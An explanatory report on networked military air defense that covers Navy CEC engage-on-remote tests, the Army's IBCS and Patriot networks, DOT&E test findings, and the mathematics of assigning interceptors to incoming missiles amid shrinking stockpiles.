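The Navy ran the first large test of CEC with most of a carrier group. By April 1994 it had fitted the system to the carrier USS *Dwight D. Eisenhower*, two Aegis cruisers, a destroyer and an amphibious ship. The ships tracked objects off Virginia amid the dense air traffic of the East Coast, with heavy jamming in some runs. APL reports that all of the ships computed the same air picture.

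In June the ships fired at drones on a range near Puerto Rico, again with jamming. Most of the drones came in just above the sea, but the *Anzio* made the first engage-on-remote shot at an easier target, a drone at high altitude. The testers stopped the *Anzio*'s own radar from reporting, so the ship had to depend on the cruiser USS *Cape St. George*. When the *Anzio* ordered the engagement, the *Cape St. George*'s radar automatically began measuring the target more often. APL reports that in the harder runs that followed, the missiles came within lethal distance "in almost all cases", but it doesn't give the number of shots or misses.

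The Mountain Top test of January and February 1996 addressed the limit that the horizon places on radar. No aircraft could carry the available fire-control radar and illuminator, so the engineers put them on a mountain on the Hawaiian island of Kauai, 3,800 feet (1,160 metres) above the sea. From there, the radar horizon for a target at an altitude of 5 metres is about 150 kilometres. The engineers also used a radar on a lower ridge, partly to supply enough common targets for gridlock.

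Each drone flew about 150 kilometres out to sea, turned and came back low. A search radar on the mountain detected it and sent measurements to the Aegis cruiser USS *Lake Erie*, and the computers at both places built the same track. The ship's order to engage caused CEC to point the mountain's more accurate fire-control radar at the drone. The ship launched an SM-2 and steered it with the mountain's data until the missile was close enough to home in on the drone using illumination from the mountain.

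In Zinger and Krill's account, all three drones were well beyond the ship's horizon, and the missiles intercepted all three, one with a direct hit. On the third attempt, the fire-control radar at first failed to find the drone because reflections off the sea were cancelling part of the signal. CEC notified the ship that the data wasn't available, and by the time the operator ordered the engagement again, the drone had left the area where this was happening. An Army account, Lang (2018) in *SMDC History*, instead reports four missiles and four kills at more than three times the usual range, but the different count doesn't affect the main result.

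The Army had no missile ready to fire, so it flew a Patriot seeker under a transport plane and simulated the rest. Lang reports 112 such runs, including some in the exercises that followed. Of these, 101 succeeded, two failed, and the testers discounted nine for problems unrelated to the system. In those later exercises, the Navy carried out five more successful engage-on-remote firings. In one, two cruisers each used radar data from the *Lake Erie* to shoot at a drone. The ships also simulated a "silent shooter", which keeps its radar off so the enemy can't detect it and fires using other ships' data.

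From 2013 the Navy tested a combination of CEC, Aegis, SM-6 and remote sensors as Naval Integrated Fire Control-Counter Air. That year the cruiser USS *Chancellorsville* intercepted a target beyond her line of sight, according to Naval Technology's *USS Chancellorsville (CG 62)*. In a June 2014 test of SM-6, the destroyer USS *John Paul Jones* used data from USS *Sampson* to fire before her own radars detected the targets. One missile hit a low supersonic target and another hit a slower one, according to Navy Recognition's *Raytheon SM-6s missiles intercept targets in engage on remote tests*. The integrated program had its own first test against a supersonic target a year later at White Sands, New Mexico, using data from an airborne sensor, according to the U.S. Army's *Navy integrated test intercepts high-speed target at White Sands Missile Range*.

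NAVSEA's *Navy Conducts First Live Fire NIFC-CA Test with F-35* (2016) describes a September 2016 test in which an unmodified F-35B fighter with no CEC set served as the sensor. The fighter sent its data over its own link to a ground station, which passed it to an Aegis system ashore. That month the cruiser USS *Princeton* also hit an over-the-horizon target with an SM-6, which NAVSEA counted as the tenth successful live-fire engage-on-remote test in a row. The capability was already in service by then, and the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, dates its first version to 2015.

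These firings showed that one unit's radar can guide another unit's interceptor. They provide much less evidence about how often the network would produce a false or mislabeled track in a crowded sky, because crews on a test range know that a drone is coming and range safety rules keep other aircraft away.

### What the Pentagon's test office found

The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is supposed to find out how weapons perform with ordinary crews in realistic conditions. CEC reached full operational capability in 2005, but the Navy has kept changing both CEC and the combat systems that use it, so the newer combinations need their own tests. Those tests have gone badly for Aegis ships with the Advanced Capability Build 16 software.

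The Navy began the tests in July 2023. According to DOT&E's *Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)* for fiscal 2023, several planned events did not take place because SM-6 missiles were unavailable and the E-2D radar planes, successors of the E-2C, were unreliable. The Navy completed some tracking and firing events, but DOT&E judged the test inadequate.

The Navy conducted no operational test of CEC on Aegis ships in fiscal 2024. It did test CEC on a *Zumwalt*-class destroyer in December 2023. DOT&E's *Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)* for fiscal 2024 reports that a supporting unit couldn't take part because its equipment failed, so the testers couldn't evaluate how CEC distributes data, one of their main objectives. The Navy also took no action that year on a 2020 recommendation to test the E-2D's version of CEC, a notable gap because the aircraft provides the long radar horizon.

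The Navy then expected to finish the Aegis evaluation on a cruiser in fiscal 2026. The cruiser test came earlier, in March 2025, when USS *Chosin* tracked targets in a CEC network with the destroyer USS *Mustin*, but hull, mechanical and electrical problems aboard the *Chosin* cut it short. DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program* reports that the exercises "revealed performance issues of both Aegis and CEC" but gives no details. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), there is still too little data to judge effectiveness, and the Navy now expects to complete the tests in fiscal 2028.

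The Navy's remaining plans for fiscal 2026, which ended on September 30, were a cyber test on Aegis ships and a review of which data it still lacked. The public may not learn whether the Navy carried them out until DOT&E's next annual report, since the last one came out in March. The reports have also become harder to find because the Pentagon removed the public links to them on security grounds, as the American watchdog group POGO noted. The files were still online on August 17.

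The Navy's claims for CEC go further than the recent tests can support, although the successful firings still count as evidence and "insufficient data" doesn't mean that the system fails. The Navy briefing *Cooperative Engagement Capability* (Alexander, 2018) lists consistent identification and track accuracy "superior to any single sensor" among the benefits. The fusion arithmetic makes the second claim plausible when the sensors are well aligned. An operational test would have to establish how often they are on today's Aegis ships, with ordinary crews and crowded airspace.

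### Which bounds remain

CEC removes the first of the six bounds on local self-defense, that the platform uses its own sensor. It removes this bound completely for an engage-on-remote shot, but only partly for a cued shot, because the ship's own radar still has to find the target. A bad measurement or a misaligned compass on one ship can now affect another ship's missile.

The ship still fires its own weapon, and the crew aboard can still switch it off. But in a remote engagement, the crew may be far from the target's path, and they can't check the track against their own radar. APL describes remote engagement as "essentially transparent" to operators, meaning that they work much as they would with local data. If they have time, they can call up a display of which sensors contribute to a track.

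Long-range interceptors had already loosened the limits on volume and on what the ship defends. CEC loosens them further because it lets a ship use more of its missiles' range against low targets and protect places well beyond its own horizon. It also weakens the argument from time, since an aircraft that detects a sea-skimming missile early can give the ship minutes of warning instead of seconds.

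Sharing radar data doesn't by itself change who approves a shot. At Mountain Top, the ship ordered every engagement, and when the first order failed, an operator had to give it again. But under the 1995 design, CEC's net control unit can set engagement rules, as well as identification rules, for every ship in the network. A ship's combat system treats a composite track much like one of its own, so an automatic mode may fire on it only if the rules allow it, and officers on another ship may have loaded those rules.

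## How the Army's IBCS separates sensors from launchers

The US Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) connects radars, control posts and launchers separately to one network, so soldiers can combine them in ways that the old air defense batteries did not allow. By contrast, a ship that fires using another ship's radar data still controls its launchers through its own combat system.

### The closed Patriot battery

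A traditional Army Patriot battery depends on one radar, an arrangement IBCS is meant to change. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026), Patriot's development began in the 1960s and the first battalion became active in May 1982, originally to defend against fast aircraft. The battery's radar finds and tracks the target and communicates with the interceptor in flight. A small crew in a control station watches the radar's picture and sends launch orders to several launchers. Batteries can exchange tracks over a data link, but each normally guides its interceptors with its own radar.

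If that radar breaks down or the enemy destroys it, the launchers can't fire, even if they are undamaged and fully loaded. The radar also faces in one direction, so the battery is weak against a missile that approaches from another. The smaller Sentinel radars, which rotate and detect low-flying aircraft, could warn a Patriot crew about a cruise missile hidden behind a hill but couldn't aim the crew's interceptors.

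As with Phalanx, the closed design at least keeps a faulty radar from misleading other units' weapons.

### The parts of the network

The US Congress's audit agency, in GAO's *Army Modernization* (2025), describes IBCS as a software-based fire control system that links sensors and weapons. The software needs several kinds of equipment around it, which the Pentagon's test office lists in DOT&E's *AIAMD* for fiscal 2020. (AIAMD, for Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense, is the name of the wider program.)

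Soldiers operate IBCS from an engagement operations center, a mobile post with computers and workstations. Batteries and the battalions above them use the same kind of center. Every workstation has the same operator screen, where soldiers watch the air picture, direct the radars and order engagements. Tactical Defense Media reports that the Army wants IBCS to replace the separate command posts of Patriot, THAAD (a high-altitude missile defense system) and the headquarters above them.

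The centers exchange data with radars and launchers over the Integrated Fire Control Network. Mobile radio relays extend the network to distant equipment. If a relay fails, the network is supposed to send the data by another route. *IBCS And The Future Of Offensive And Defensive Integrated Fires* (Williams, 2026) calls this design a "self-healing mesh network". Rerouting can help a launcher only if it still has a working relay within reach. In a 2016 test, relays broke down several times, and each time the operators lost the use of the radar or launcher connected through the relay.

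Existing Patriot and Sentinel equipment needs an adapter, called a hardware interface kit, to join the network. The kit connects a radar or launcher to either a center or a relay. Newer equipment can join without a kit. For example, the launcher of the Indirect Fire Protection Capability (IFPC), a weapon against cruise missiles and drones, has its own networking equipment.

IFPC is also the simplest example of separating sensors from launchers. DOT&E's *Indirect Fire Protection Capability Increment 2 (IFPC Inc 2)* describes a platoon with four launchers, one operations center, one Sentinel radar and at least one relay. The launcher carries missiles, a generator and a GPS receiver but no radar, so it relies on the Sentinel to find targets. A data link updates the missile in flight until its heat-seeking sensor takes over.

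### One cruise missile, step by step

Suppose a cruise missile is flying toward an airfield at 250 metres per second, 50 metres above the ground. A Patriot radar and its launchers stand beside the runway, but a ridge 10 kilometres away blocks the radar's view of anything flying low behind it. On its own, the battery first detects the missile as it crosses the ridge, 40 seconds before impact. If the crew launches an interceptor 15 seconds later and it averages 900 metres per second, it reaches the missile about 5 kilometres from the runway.

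With IBCS, a Sentinel on the far side of the ridge can detect the same missile 45 kilometres out, three minutes before impact. The times in this example are invented, but the steps follow public descriptions of the system.

| Seconds after detection | Missile's distance from the airfield | Equipment | Soldiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 km | The Sentinel detects the missile and sends its data through a relay | No action needed |
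| 10 | 42.5 km | The software forms a track | See the track appear on the screen |
| 30 | 37.5 km | The software classifies the track as a cruise missile | Accept or change the identification |
| 40 | 35 km | The software recommends a launcher and an interceptor | Review the recommendation |
| 60 | 30 km | The launcher fires | Order the engagement just before |
| 86 | 23.5 km | The interceptor reaches the missile | Watch for the result |
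| 95 | 21 km | New radar data show whether the missile is still flying | Order a second shot if it is |

Before the missile appears, soldiers have chosen to put a Sentinel radar beyond the ridge, listed the airfield as a place to defend, and loaded the rules for identifying aircraft. If the Sentinel were on the near side of the ridge, the extra two minutes would be lost.

When several radars see the missile, IBCS combines their data into a composite track, much as CEC does. In its public descriptions, the Army doesn't explain which center combines the data or what happens if two centers reach different results. It also doesn't say how long it takes for a radar's measurement to appear as a track on the screen, a delay that matters most if the missile turns.

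The soldier at the screen may need permission from others, often at a higher headquarters, to identify a target or fire on it. During the 2016 test, soldiers could not coordinate effectively with those people, partly because the software was immature. If getting permission takes two minutes, delivering a track within seconds does little to speed up the response.

The public evidence is clearer about the step between recommendation and launch. Roque's *US Army's IBCS network cruising through limited user test* describes a 2020 firing in which the software presented soldiers with engagement solutions and the soldiers launched the interceptors. Roque doesn't say how long the soldiers had, whether they considered alternatives, or whether the screen showed which radars the track depended on.

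After launch, the ridge still hides the cruise missile from the Patriot radar, but the interceptor climbs high enough for a transmitter near the launcher to send it updates based on the Sentinel's track. In the last few seconds, the radar in the interceptor's nose finds the target. The interception takes place more than 13 kilometres behind the ridge, so the battery's own radar never detects the cruise missile.

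This separation means that the people who order an engagement can be in a center some distance from the launcher, whereas a ship's crew is on board with its weapons. The soldiers who set up and reload the launcher may know nothing about the target. They could still disable a faulty launcher by hand, but they would have little reason to suspect a fault in a track they have never seen.

It is also unclear what IBCS is allowed to do without a soldier's order. Patriot already has an automatic mode. Williams writes that IBCS can pass data on an enemy launch to offensive and defensive systems for "automated engagement or rapid-human decision", but that passage describes a future combination of air defense and counterattack that the Army has only prototyped. Neither Williams nor the test reports say whether an automatic mode may fire on a track that comes entirely from another unit's radar. Such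 a mode would go well beyond what the old Patriot battery did, because nobody at the launcher's own radar could have seen the target.

### From failed workstations to working intercepts

IBCS did badly in its first big test with soldiers, a limited user test from March to May 2016. The Army ran the system for three 72-hour periods, fired missiles in two flight tests and simulated other attacks. DOT&E's *AIAMD* for fiscal 2016 put the chance of getting through 72 hours without a failure that stopped the system at 6 percent, against a requirement of 90 percent. If failures come at a constant average rate, that is one failure every 26 hours, compared with a required rate of one every 680 hours. Workstations froze during missions, and for most of the long runs they showed several false tracks when only one test aircraft was flying. The Army put its production decision on hold.

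The next limited user test took place at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico from July to September 2020. It had five phases:

- sustained operations against simulated threats
- sustained operations against live aircraft
- two missile flight tests
- packing up and setting up the equipment
- a simulated cyberattack

In the August flight test, two drones imitating cruise missiles flew low through a mountain range, maneuvering in formation. The Army had spread two Patriot radars, two Sentinels, three Patriot launchers, four operations centers and seven relays across 50 kilometres. Testers used a jammer to knock out one relay. Soldiers then fired two PAC-3 interceptors, the newer type of Patriot missile, and hit both drones. Officials told reporters that day that they believed the network had rerouted the lost relay's data, but they had not yet verified this.

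DOT&E found the software more stable and the hardware more reliable than in 2016. But it couldn't send its own observers because of the pandemic, and faults in the simulators for Patriot radars and launchers made it hard to judge how well the system worked. In some events, the air picture also differed between operations centers. This is a serious problem for a network meant to give everyone the same picture, because soldiers in two centers could both fire at the same missile and leave another alone.

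An initial operational test is meant to determine whether a weapon is ready for full production. In January 2022, the Army split the IBCS test into two phases because of software faults it already knew about, according to DOT&E's *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)* for fiscal 2022. From January to March, soldiers operated the system against live aircraft and simulated attacks, carried out two missile flight tests, and found more faults. After software changes, the second phase ran from August to October and included a third flight test. DOT&E planned to judge the integrated defense only on data from the second phase, which is reasonable for assessing the repaired software but leaves less data.

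DOT&E's *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)* for fiscal 2023 calls the test adequate, but the office gave its verdict on effectiveness in a classified report in March 2023. The Pentagon approved full-rate production the next month. Weeks later, the program reached initial operational capability, according to Pierce (2023), in *Integrated Battle Command System Supports Successful Integration*. The approval shows that officials considered the system good enough to buy in quantity, but not how it performed against a large raid. In fiscal 2024, DOT&E was still asking the Army to demonstrate fixes for the faults in the classified report.

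The follow-on test began late, in June 2025, because the simulators meant to create a realistic attack weren't ready. The Army still hadn't fully solved that problem when the test started. On October 2, soldiers of the 3rd Battalion, 43rd Air Defense Artillery Regiment (3-43) destroyed two maneuvering cruise missiles, each with the first interceptor. Pierce (2025), in *U.S. Army Conducts Missile Flight Test with Integrated Battle Command System*, says this happened "in a contested environment" but doesn't specify the interference. DOT&E expected the remaining tests to finish between January and March 2026 and planned another classified report.

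### What the manufacturer's count leaves out

The most recent publicly reported firings took place in late April 2026. A press release from the manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, reprinted as WebWire's *Tested and Trusted*, describes two separate demonstrations with newer equipment. In one, IBCS used the Sentinel A4, an improved version of the Sentinel radar, to track targets for the new IFPC launcher. The other used the Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor (LTAMDS), which covers all directions and will replace the Patriot radar, and ended with an interception.

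The company, which sells the system, counts these events as its 34th consecutive successful flight test and 44th intercept. The release doesn't list the tests or explain what would have counted as a failure. The count also leaves out cancelled firings. During the 2024 IFPC demonstration, the Army cancelled the one missile test that was to include several targets.

Even taken at face value, 34 successful tests in a row don't rule out a failure rate of 8 percent, because a system that failed that often would still have about a 6 percent chance of passing them all. The more important limit is that the tests averaged only 1.3 intercepts each, or 44 in total. They are good evidence that soldiers can connect a radar to a distant launcher and hit a target. But an attacker trying to saturate the defense might send dozens of missiles and drones at once. The network would then have to keep their tracks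 separate, and soldiers would have to review many recommendations within a minute or two.

Firing dozens of real interceptors would be very expensive, so the Army depends on simulation to test large raids. The simulators have been a recurring weakness. In the 2024 IFPC demonstration, the simulation failed to produce a missile flight for most of the engagements soldiers ordered, and DOT&E discarded the results of that phase. The 2022 test is better evidence because it used simulators that testers had approved, but its detailed results are secret.

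The public accounts also describe only limited jamming. The loss of one relay in 2020 was a fair test of rerouting, but an enemy could jam several relays and radars together when the crew didn't expect it. A test in November 2023 had four days of live flying with no interference. According to DOT&E's *Integrated Fires Test Campaign (IFTC)*, the test connected one LTAMDS radar to one operations center and four simulated Patriot launchers. The 2024 campaign added IFPC but put it on a separate network from LTAMDS.

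To test IBCS in crowded airspace, the Army needs aircraft that behave like friendly and civilian traffic. It has too few of its own and depends on help from the Air Force and Navy. Sustained live flying tests identification better than a missile shot on a cleared range does. But DOT&E doesn't publish how often the soldiers or software misidentified an aircraft, so the public can't compare IBCS with the older batteries on that point.

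### Poland, Guam and the Army's own battalions

Poland was the first American ally to make IBCS fully operational, Notes from Poland reported. Its defense ministry declared full operational capability in December 2025 for the Patriot units of Wisła, the country's medium-range air defense program. The declaration covers a squadron based at Sochaczew. According to Defence Industry Europe's *Poland's first Patriot air defence squadron reaches Full Operational Capability*, Poland bought four Patriot fire units with IBCS in the program's first phase. Earlier in 2025, Polish forces had test-fired the system at Ustka on the Baltic coast.

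Poland intends to build a much larger network. In 2023, the US State Department approved the sale of 93 operations centers and 175 relays, according to TVN24's *Poland reaches initial operational readiness with Patriot system integration*. Many of these would serve Narew, Poland's short-range air defense program. Full operational capability for the first squadron is a milestone, but Poland does not yet have the nationwide system it has planned.

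The American schedule has slipped. *US Army to test missile defense command system with THAAD weapon* (Judson, 2024) reported in early 2024 that the Army planned to give IBCS to its first unit around spring 2025. An Army official told Defense Daily that the service can't pull Patriot units out of operations to modernize them and has to wait until they return. As of March 2026, the Army still needed the results of the follow-on test before deciding whether to release IBCS fully to its Patriot battalions. Northrop Grumman's July release describes the system as "fielded" for commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific, while Shephard's *Northrop Grumman pushing ahead with smaller Integrated Battle Command System* said in September that US forces were still introducing it. Both can be true, because equipment may reach a region well before a whole battalion converts to it.

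By November 2025, the Pentagon had moved prototype air defense equipment to Guam and similar systems to South Korea, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. sends prototype missile defense systems to Guam* (2025), which cited Stars and Stripes. The systems being tested in the two places included IBCS, LTAMDS, IFPC and Patriot launchers.

Guam, a western Pacific island with major American military bases, is to get a permanent battalion with both Patriot and IFPC. TWZ's *New Patriot Battalion To Bolster Guam's Defenses Within Months* reported in August 2026 that the 3-43 would be established there in October. About 120 of its soldiers were already on the island, and the weapons were due over the following months. The battalion fired in the October 2025 test and had long been the Army's test unit for IBCS, so its soldiers should know the system better than anyone else in the Army. However, DOT&E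 had warned in 2024 that sending prototypes overseas could leave too few for testing at home.

The radar for Guam is less ready. After a 2024 assessment, DOT&E judged it "not currently suitable" in *Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor (LTAMDS)* because it was unreliable and took too long to set up and pack away. The Army nevertheless planned to send two specially configured prototypes to the island in fiscal 2027, which began this October. The 2026 tests meant to support that decision would not cover cybersecurity or the combined effects of cyberattack and jamming. They would also be the first chance to connect the new radars, Patriot launchers and IFPC on the same network.

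Guam's defense will also include Navy equipment, so soldiers there will need more than the Army's air picture. Lockheed Martin (2026) describes an August prototype that merges live data from IBCS and Aegis Guam, the island's version of the Navy's Aegis system. The company says its AI examined hundreds of tracks and recommended the best response to each threat, while commanders could see which weapons were available across the area.

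## Choosing which launcher fires at which target

When a network gives several launchers the same track, more than one can often reach the same missile. If each crew fires at the target it is most likely to hit, several crews may waste interceptors on one missile while another missile gets through. Weapon assignment therefore works better when it covers all the launchers together.

### Two launchers and two missiles

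Suppose launchers A and B have one interceptor each, and two missiles are approaching. A hits missile 1 with probability 0.9 and missile 2 with probability 0.8. B hits missile 1 with probability 0.8 and cannot reach missile 2.

If each crew chooses its own target, both fire at missile 1, because it is A's best shot and B's only shot. Missile 1 then gets through only if both interceptors miss, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, but missile 2 is certain to get through.

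| Plan | Chance that missile 1 gets through | Chance that missile 2 gets through | Expected number getting through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each launcher takes its best shot | 0.02 | 1 | 1.02 |
| A fires at missile 2, B at missile 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The coordinated plan's advantage doesn't depend on precise probabilities. The plan would be worse than two separate best shots only if A's chance against missile 2 were below 0.18 instead of 0.8.

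For any number of launchers and missiles, the task is to choose the shots that minimize

Σ<sub>j</sub> V<sub>j</sub> Π<sub>i</sub> (1 − p<sub>ij</sub>)<sup>x<sub>ij</sub></sup>

where

- i stands for a launcher and j for an incoming missile
- V<sub>j</sub> is the value of what the defenders lose if missile j gets through
- p<sub>ij</sub> is the chance that one interceptor from launcher i destroys missile j
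- x<sub>ij</sub> is the number of interceptors that launcher i fires at missile j.

Π means multiplying over all launchers, which gives the chance that every interceptor fired at missile j misses. Σ means adding up the resulting losses over all missiles. The planner can choose only the x<sub>ij</sub>, which must be whole numbers, and no launcher can fire more interceptors than it has. In the example both values are 1, so the sum is the expected number of missiles that get through. Like Bath's formula for repeated shots, this one assumes that interceptors hit or miss independently.

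*Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Norkin, 2026) adds an upper limit on the chance that any one missile gets through. Meeting such a limit can take several interceptors per missile. If each interceptor independently has a 0.8 chance of stopping a missile, keeping the risk from that missile below 1 percent takes three.

Coordination can matter just as much in a larger raid. Hong (2026), in *On the problem of assigning multiple interceptors over multiple aerial threats*, proves that if all the interceptors are alike and all the missiles are alike, the best plan for a single volley is to spread the shots as evenly as possible. In one of Hong's examples, defenders fire 21 interceptors, each with a 0.8 chance of hitting its target, at ten missiles. With an even spread, 3.7 percent of the missiles get through on average. If the defenders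 pick targets at random, some missiles get four or five interceptors and others get none, and the average rises to 17.4 percent. The difference shrinks when interceptors are plentiful or inaccurate. Random choice understates what crews can do without a network, since they can divide the sky into sectors beforehand, but that works poorly if most of the attack comes through one sector.

### Why large cases are hard

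A computer can check every possible plan only when the raid is small. If each of 20 interceptors can be assigned to any of 20 missiles, there are 20<sup>20</sup>, or about 10<sup>26</sup>, possible plans. At a billion plans a second, checking them would take more than 3 billion years.

If each missile gets exactly one interceptor, every pairing adds a fixed amount to the total, and standard methods find the best plan quickly even when there are many possible plans. The problem is harder when several launchers may fire at the same missile, because the value of each shot then depends on the others. In the two-launcher example, B's shot at missile 1 reduces the expected number of missiles getting through by 0.8 if A fires elsewhere, but by only 0.08 if A also fires at missile 1. *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1986 proof that the general problem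 is NP-complete, which in practice means that no known method solves every large case both exactly and quickly.

One common shortcut is the greedy method. The computer starts with no shots planned and repeatedly adds the one that reduces the expected loss most. This is fast and often works well, but it fails on the two-launcher example even with full information. The most useful first shot is A at missile 1. B can then only add a second shot at the same missile, so the expected loss is again 1.02. The computer can fix this by revising its plan. Moving A to missile 2 raises the risk from missile 1 by 0.18 but lowers the risk from missile 2 by 0.8, so the total falls to 0.4. More elaborate methods also try larger or partly random changes to avoid getting stuck on a plan that no single change can improve.

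Mammadov and colleagues divide this work among the platforms, without a central computer. In each round, every platform calculates how much each possible change to its own shots would reduce the total loss, and sends its list of useful changes to the others. Each platform then merges the lists and accepts changes from the top down, skipping any that involve a weapon or missile already affected by an accepted change. The total reduction in loss therefore equals the sum of the reductions calculated for the accepted changes. The two-launcher example takes three rounds. A targets missile 1 in the first, B also targets missile 1 in the second, and A switches to missile 2 in the third.

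In simulations of 100 small random problems, the method came very close to the best plan within one or two rounds of messages. It also beat two older methods on problems with up to 30 targets and 150 weapons, although one of those methods can send only one weapon to each target. The paper recommends the approach for networks with poor communications. But each platform waits for the lists from all the others before it updates the plan, so losing contact with one could hold up the rest. The platforms must also agree on which missile is which and on the value of each.

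Exact methods have also improved a great deal. *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon-Target Assignment Problem* reports that earlier exact methods could not solve a case with even 20 weapons and 20 targets. Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2004) solved cases with 80 of each in *Exact and Heuristic Methods for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem*. Their programs split the possible plans into groups and calculate, for each group, a loss that no plan in it can beat. If a plan already found has a lower loss, the program discards the whole group without checking its members. Bertsimas and Paskov (2025) developed this approach further in *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut* and report that it scales to 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets on a laptop.

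Norkin instead uses logarithms to turn the product in the formula into a sum. An interceptor with a 0.8 chance of stopping the missile contributes −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. Two contribute 3.22, so the chance that the missile gets through is e<sup>−3.22</sup>, or 0.04. Norkin then replaces the exponential curve with short straight lines, which lets ordinary planning software solve the problem to any accuracy the user chooses.

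Computing time is no longer much of an obstacle for a single volley with known inputs, but getting the inputs right is harder. The hit probabilities depend on track quality and the attacker's countermeasures, and radar cannot measure the values V<sub>j</sub>.

### What each place is worth

Suppose three missiles are heading for places valued at 10, 6 and 5. The defenders have two interceptors, each with a 0.8 chance of stopping the missile it is fired at. The table gives the expected loss under four plans, first with these values and then with the third place's value raised from 5 to 7.

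| Places the interceptors defend | Loss if the third place is worth 5 | Loss if the third place is worth 7 |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | **8.2** | 10.2 |
| First and third | 9.0 | **9.4** |
| Second and third | 12.2 | 12.6 |
| First only, with both interceptors | 11.4 | 13.4 |

With the original values, the best plan leaves the third place undefended. If the third place's value rises from 5 to 7, the best plan leaves the second undefended instead, even though the missiles, radars and interceptors are the same. If the second and third places stay at 6 and 5 and the first is worth more than 30, the best plan uses both interceptors to defend the first and leaves the other two undefended.

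The value assigned to each place might stand for its number of residents, the cost of repairs or its military use. Either a small air base or a large town could rank higher, depending on which measure the planners use. A program that leaves the values out and minimizes the number of missiles getting through still makes a choice, because it counts a village as much as a city.

In a network that defends a region, somebody has to decide how much each place is worth relative to the others, including other people's homes. This is true whether an officer, an optimizer or a learned program makes the final launcher assignments. A lone ship defending itself avoids the problem because every missile threatens the same ship. In practice the values have to be set before the attack, since there is no time to debate the worth of a town while a missile is on its way. A soldier who reviews a recommended launcher,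 as in IBCS, may therefore be approving values that someone else chose weeks earlier.

Choosing which of two places to defend is easiest when one is an empty field. Iran fired more than 500 missiles at Israel in June 2025. The Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported that defenders probably let 272 fall in open areas and tried to intercept 258, according to *Report Estimates US Used $1.25 Billion Worth of THAAD Interceptors*. When people live in both places, choosing whom to leave undefended is also a moral decision.

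In *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026) argue that for Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, officials should write the rules for automatic engagements in advance. They point out that the contracts awarded so far paid for interceptors and launches but not for the rule that connects a sensor to a shooter.

### Saving interceptors for the next wave

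The basic formula covers only one attack. Any interceptor that might hit lowers the expected loss, so the best plan for that attack uses every interceptor that can reach a target. Norkin and Mammadov and colleagues correct for this by adding a cost for each shot, so that a launcher fires only if the shot is likely to prevent a loss greater than that cost.

When factories can't replace an interceptor before the next attack, its value depends more on what it could do later than on its purchase price. Suppose a commander has one left, with a 0.8 chance of a hit, and a missile is heading for a place worth 5. Firing now prevents an expected loss of 0.8 × 5 = 4. If there is a 60 percent chance that the next wave will include a missile aimed at a place worth 10, saving the interceptor prevents an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 = 4.8. By this calculation, the commander should let the first missile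 through. If the chance is only 40 percent, saving the interceptor prevents an expected loss of 3.2, and the commander should fire now. The decision can therefore depend on a guess about the enemy's next attack.

Defenders can also save interceptors by firing one at a time. Two interceptors launched together, each with an 80 percent chance of hitting, stop a missile 96 percent of the time. If the crew fires one, checks the result and fires the second only after a miss, the chance of stopping the missile is the same, but the crew uses an average of 1.2 interceptors instead of 2. Against 400 missiles, that averages 480 interceptors instead of 800. Firing one at a time takes longer, which is one reason a network's earlier detection is valuable even when it doesn't make any individual shot more likely to hit.

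Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback*, study attacks in which the defenders fire a fixed number of shots per round and see which missiles survive before firing again. If all the missiles are equally hard to hit, the best rule is to spread each round's shots evenly over the survivors. If they aren't, the best rule depends on the commander's goal, such as stopping every missile by a deadline or wasting as few shots as possible. A person therefore still has to choose the goal, even when all the defended places have the same value. Because the defenders must use all of each round's shots, the model can't show when to hold some back.

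The question of which launcher should fire at which target has become urgent in recent wars. Over 15 months of fighting the Houthis in the Red Sea, the US Navy fired 120 SM-2s, 80 SM-6s, 20 other defensive missiles and 160 rounds from its five-inch guns, according to TWZ's *Navy Just Revealed Tally Of Surface-To-Air Missiles Fired*. *Navy's Fight in Red Sea Used 220 Missiles* (2025) gives the cost of an SM-2 as about $2 million and an SM-6 as about $4 million, so the SM-2s and SM-6s fired cost around $560 million in total.

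Attacks with ballistic missiles use up interceptors much faster. During the 12-day war of June 2025, American forces reportedly fired more than 150 THAAD interceptors and about 80 SM-3s, ship-launched missiles that can hit targets in space. These figures come from *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS.

The war with Iran that began on February 28, 2026 used up interceptors even faster. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports a CSIS estimate that the United States used between 1,060 and 1,430 of its newest Patriot interceptors in the first 39 days, from a stock of 2,330. That is roughly 27 to 37 a day, compared with about 15 missiles a month in the Red Sea. Axios' *Iran war drives multi-year missile defense gap* (2026) reports that the Pentagon was to receive only 172 new Patriot interceptors in all of fiscal 2026.

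CSIS estimated that 759 to 827 Patriot interceptors remained by late July, along with 234 to 278 THAAD interceptors, down from 452 before the war. Svan (2026), writing in Stars and Stripes, also cites a CNN report that the United States had used nearly 80 percent of its THAAD interceptors, which would leave about 90 of the 452. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called CNN's reporting "NOT TRUE". The estimates differ too much to establish the exact number, but even the higher ones leave little for a second large war. CSIS analysts thought there were enough interceptors for any plausible fighting with Iran and were more worried about a war with China.

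Park, in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, warns that a shortage of interceptors may force the United States and its partners to take more risks. They could fire one interceptor where they used to fire two, or let more missiles fall on places they value less. If each interceptor has a 0.8 chance of hitting, firing one at each of 400 missiles would let about 80 through, compared with about 16 if the defenders fire two.

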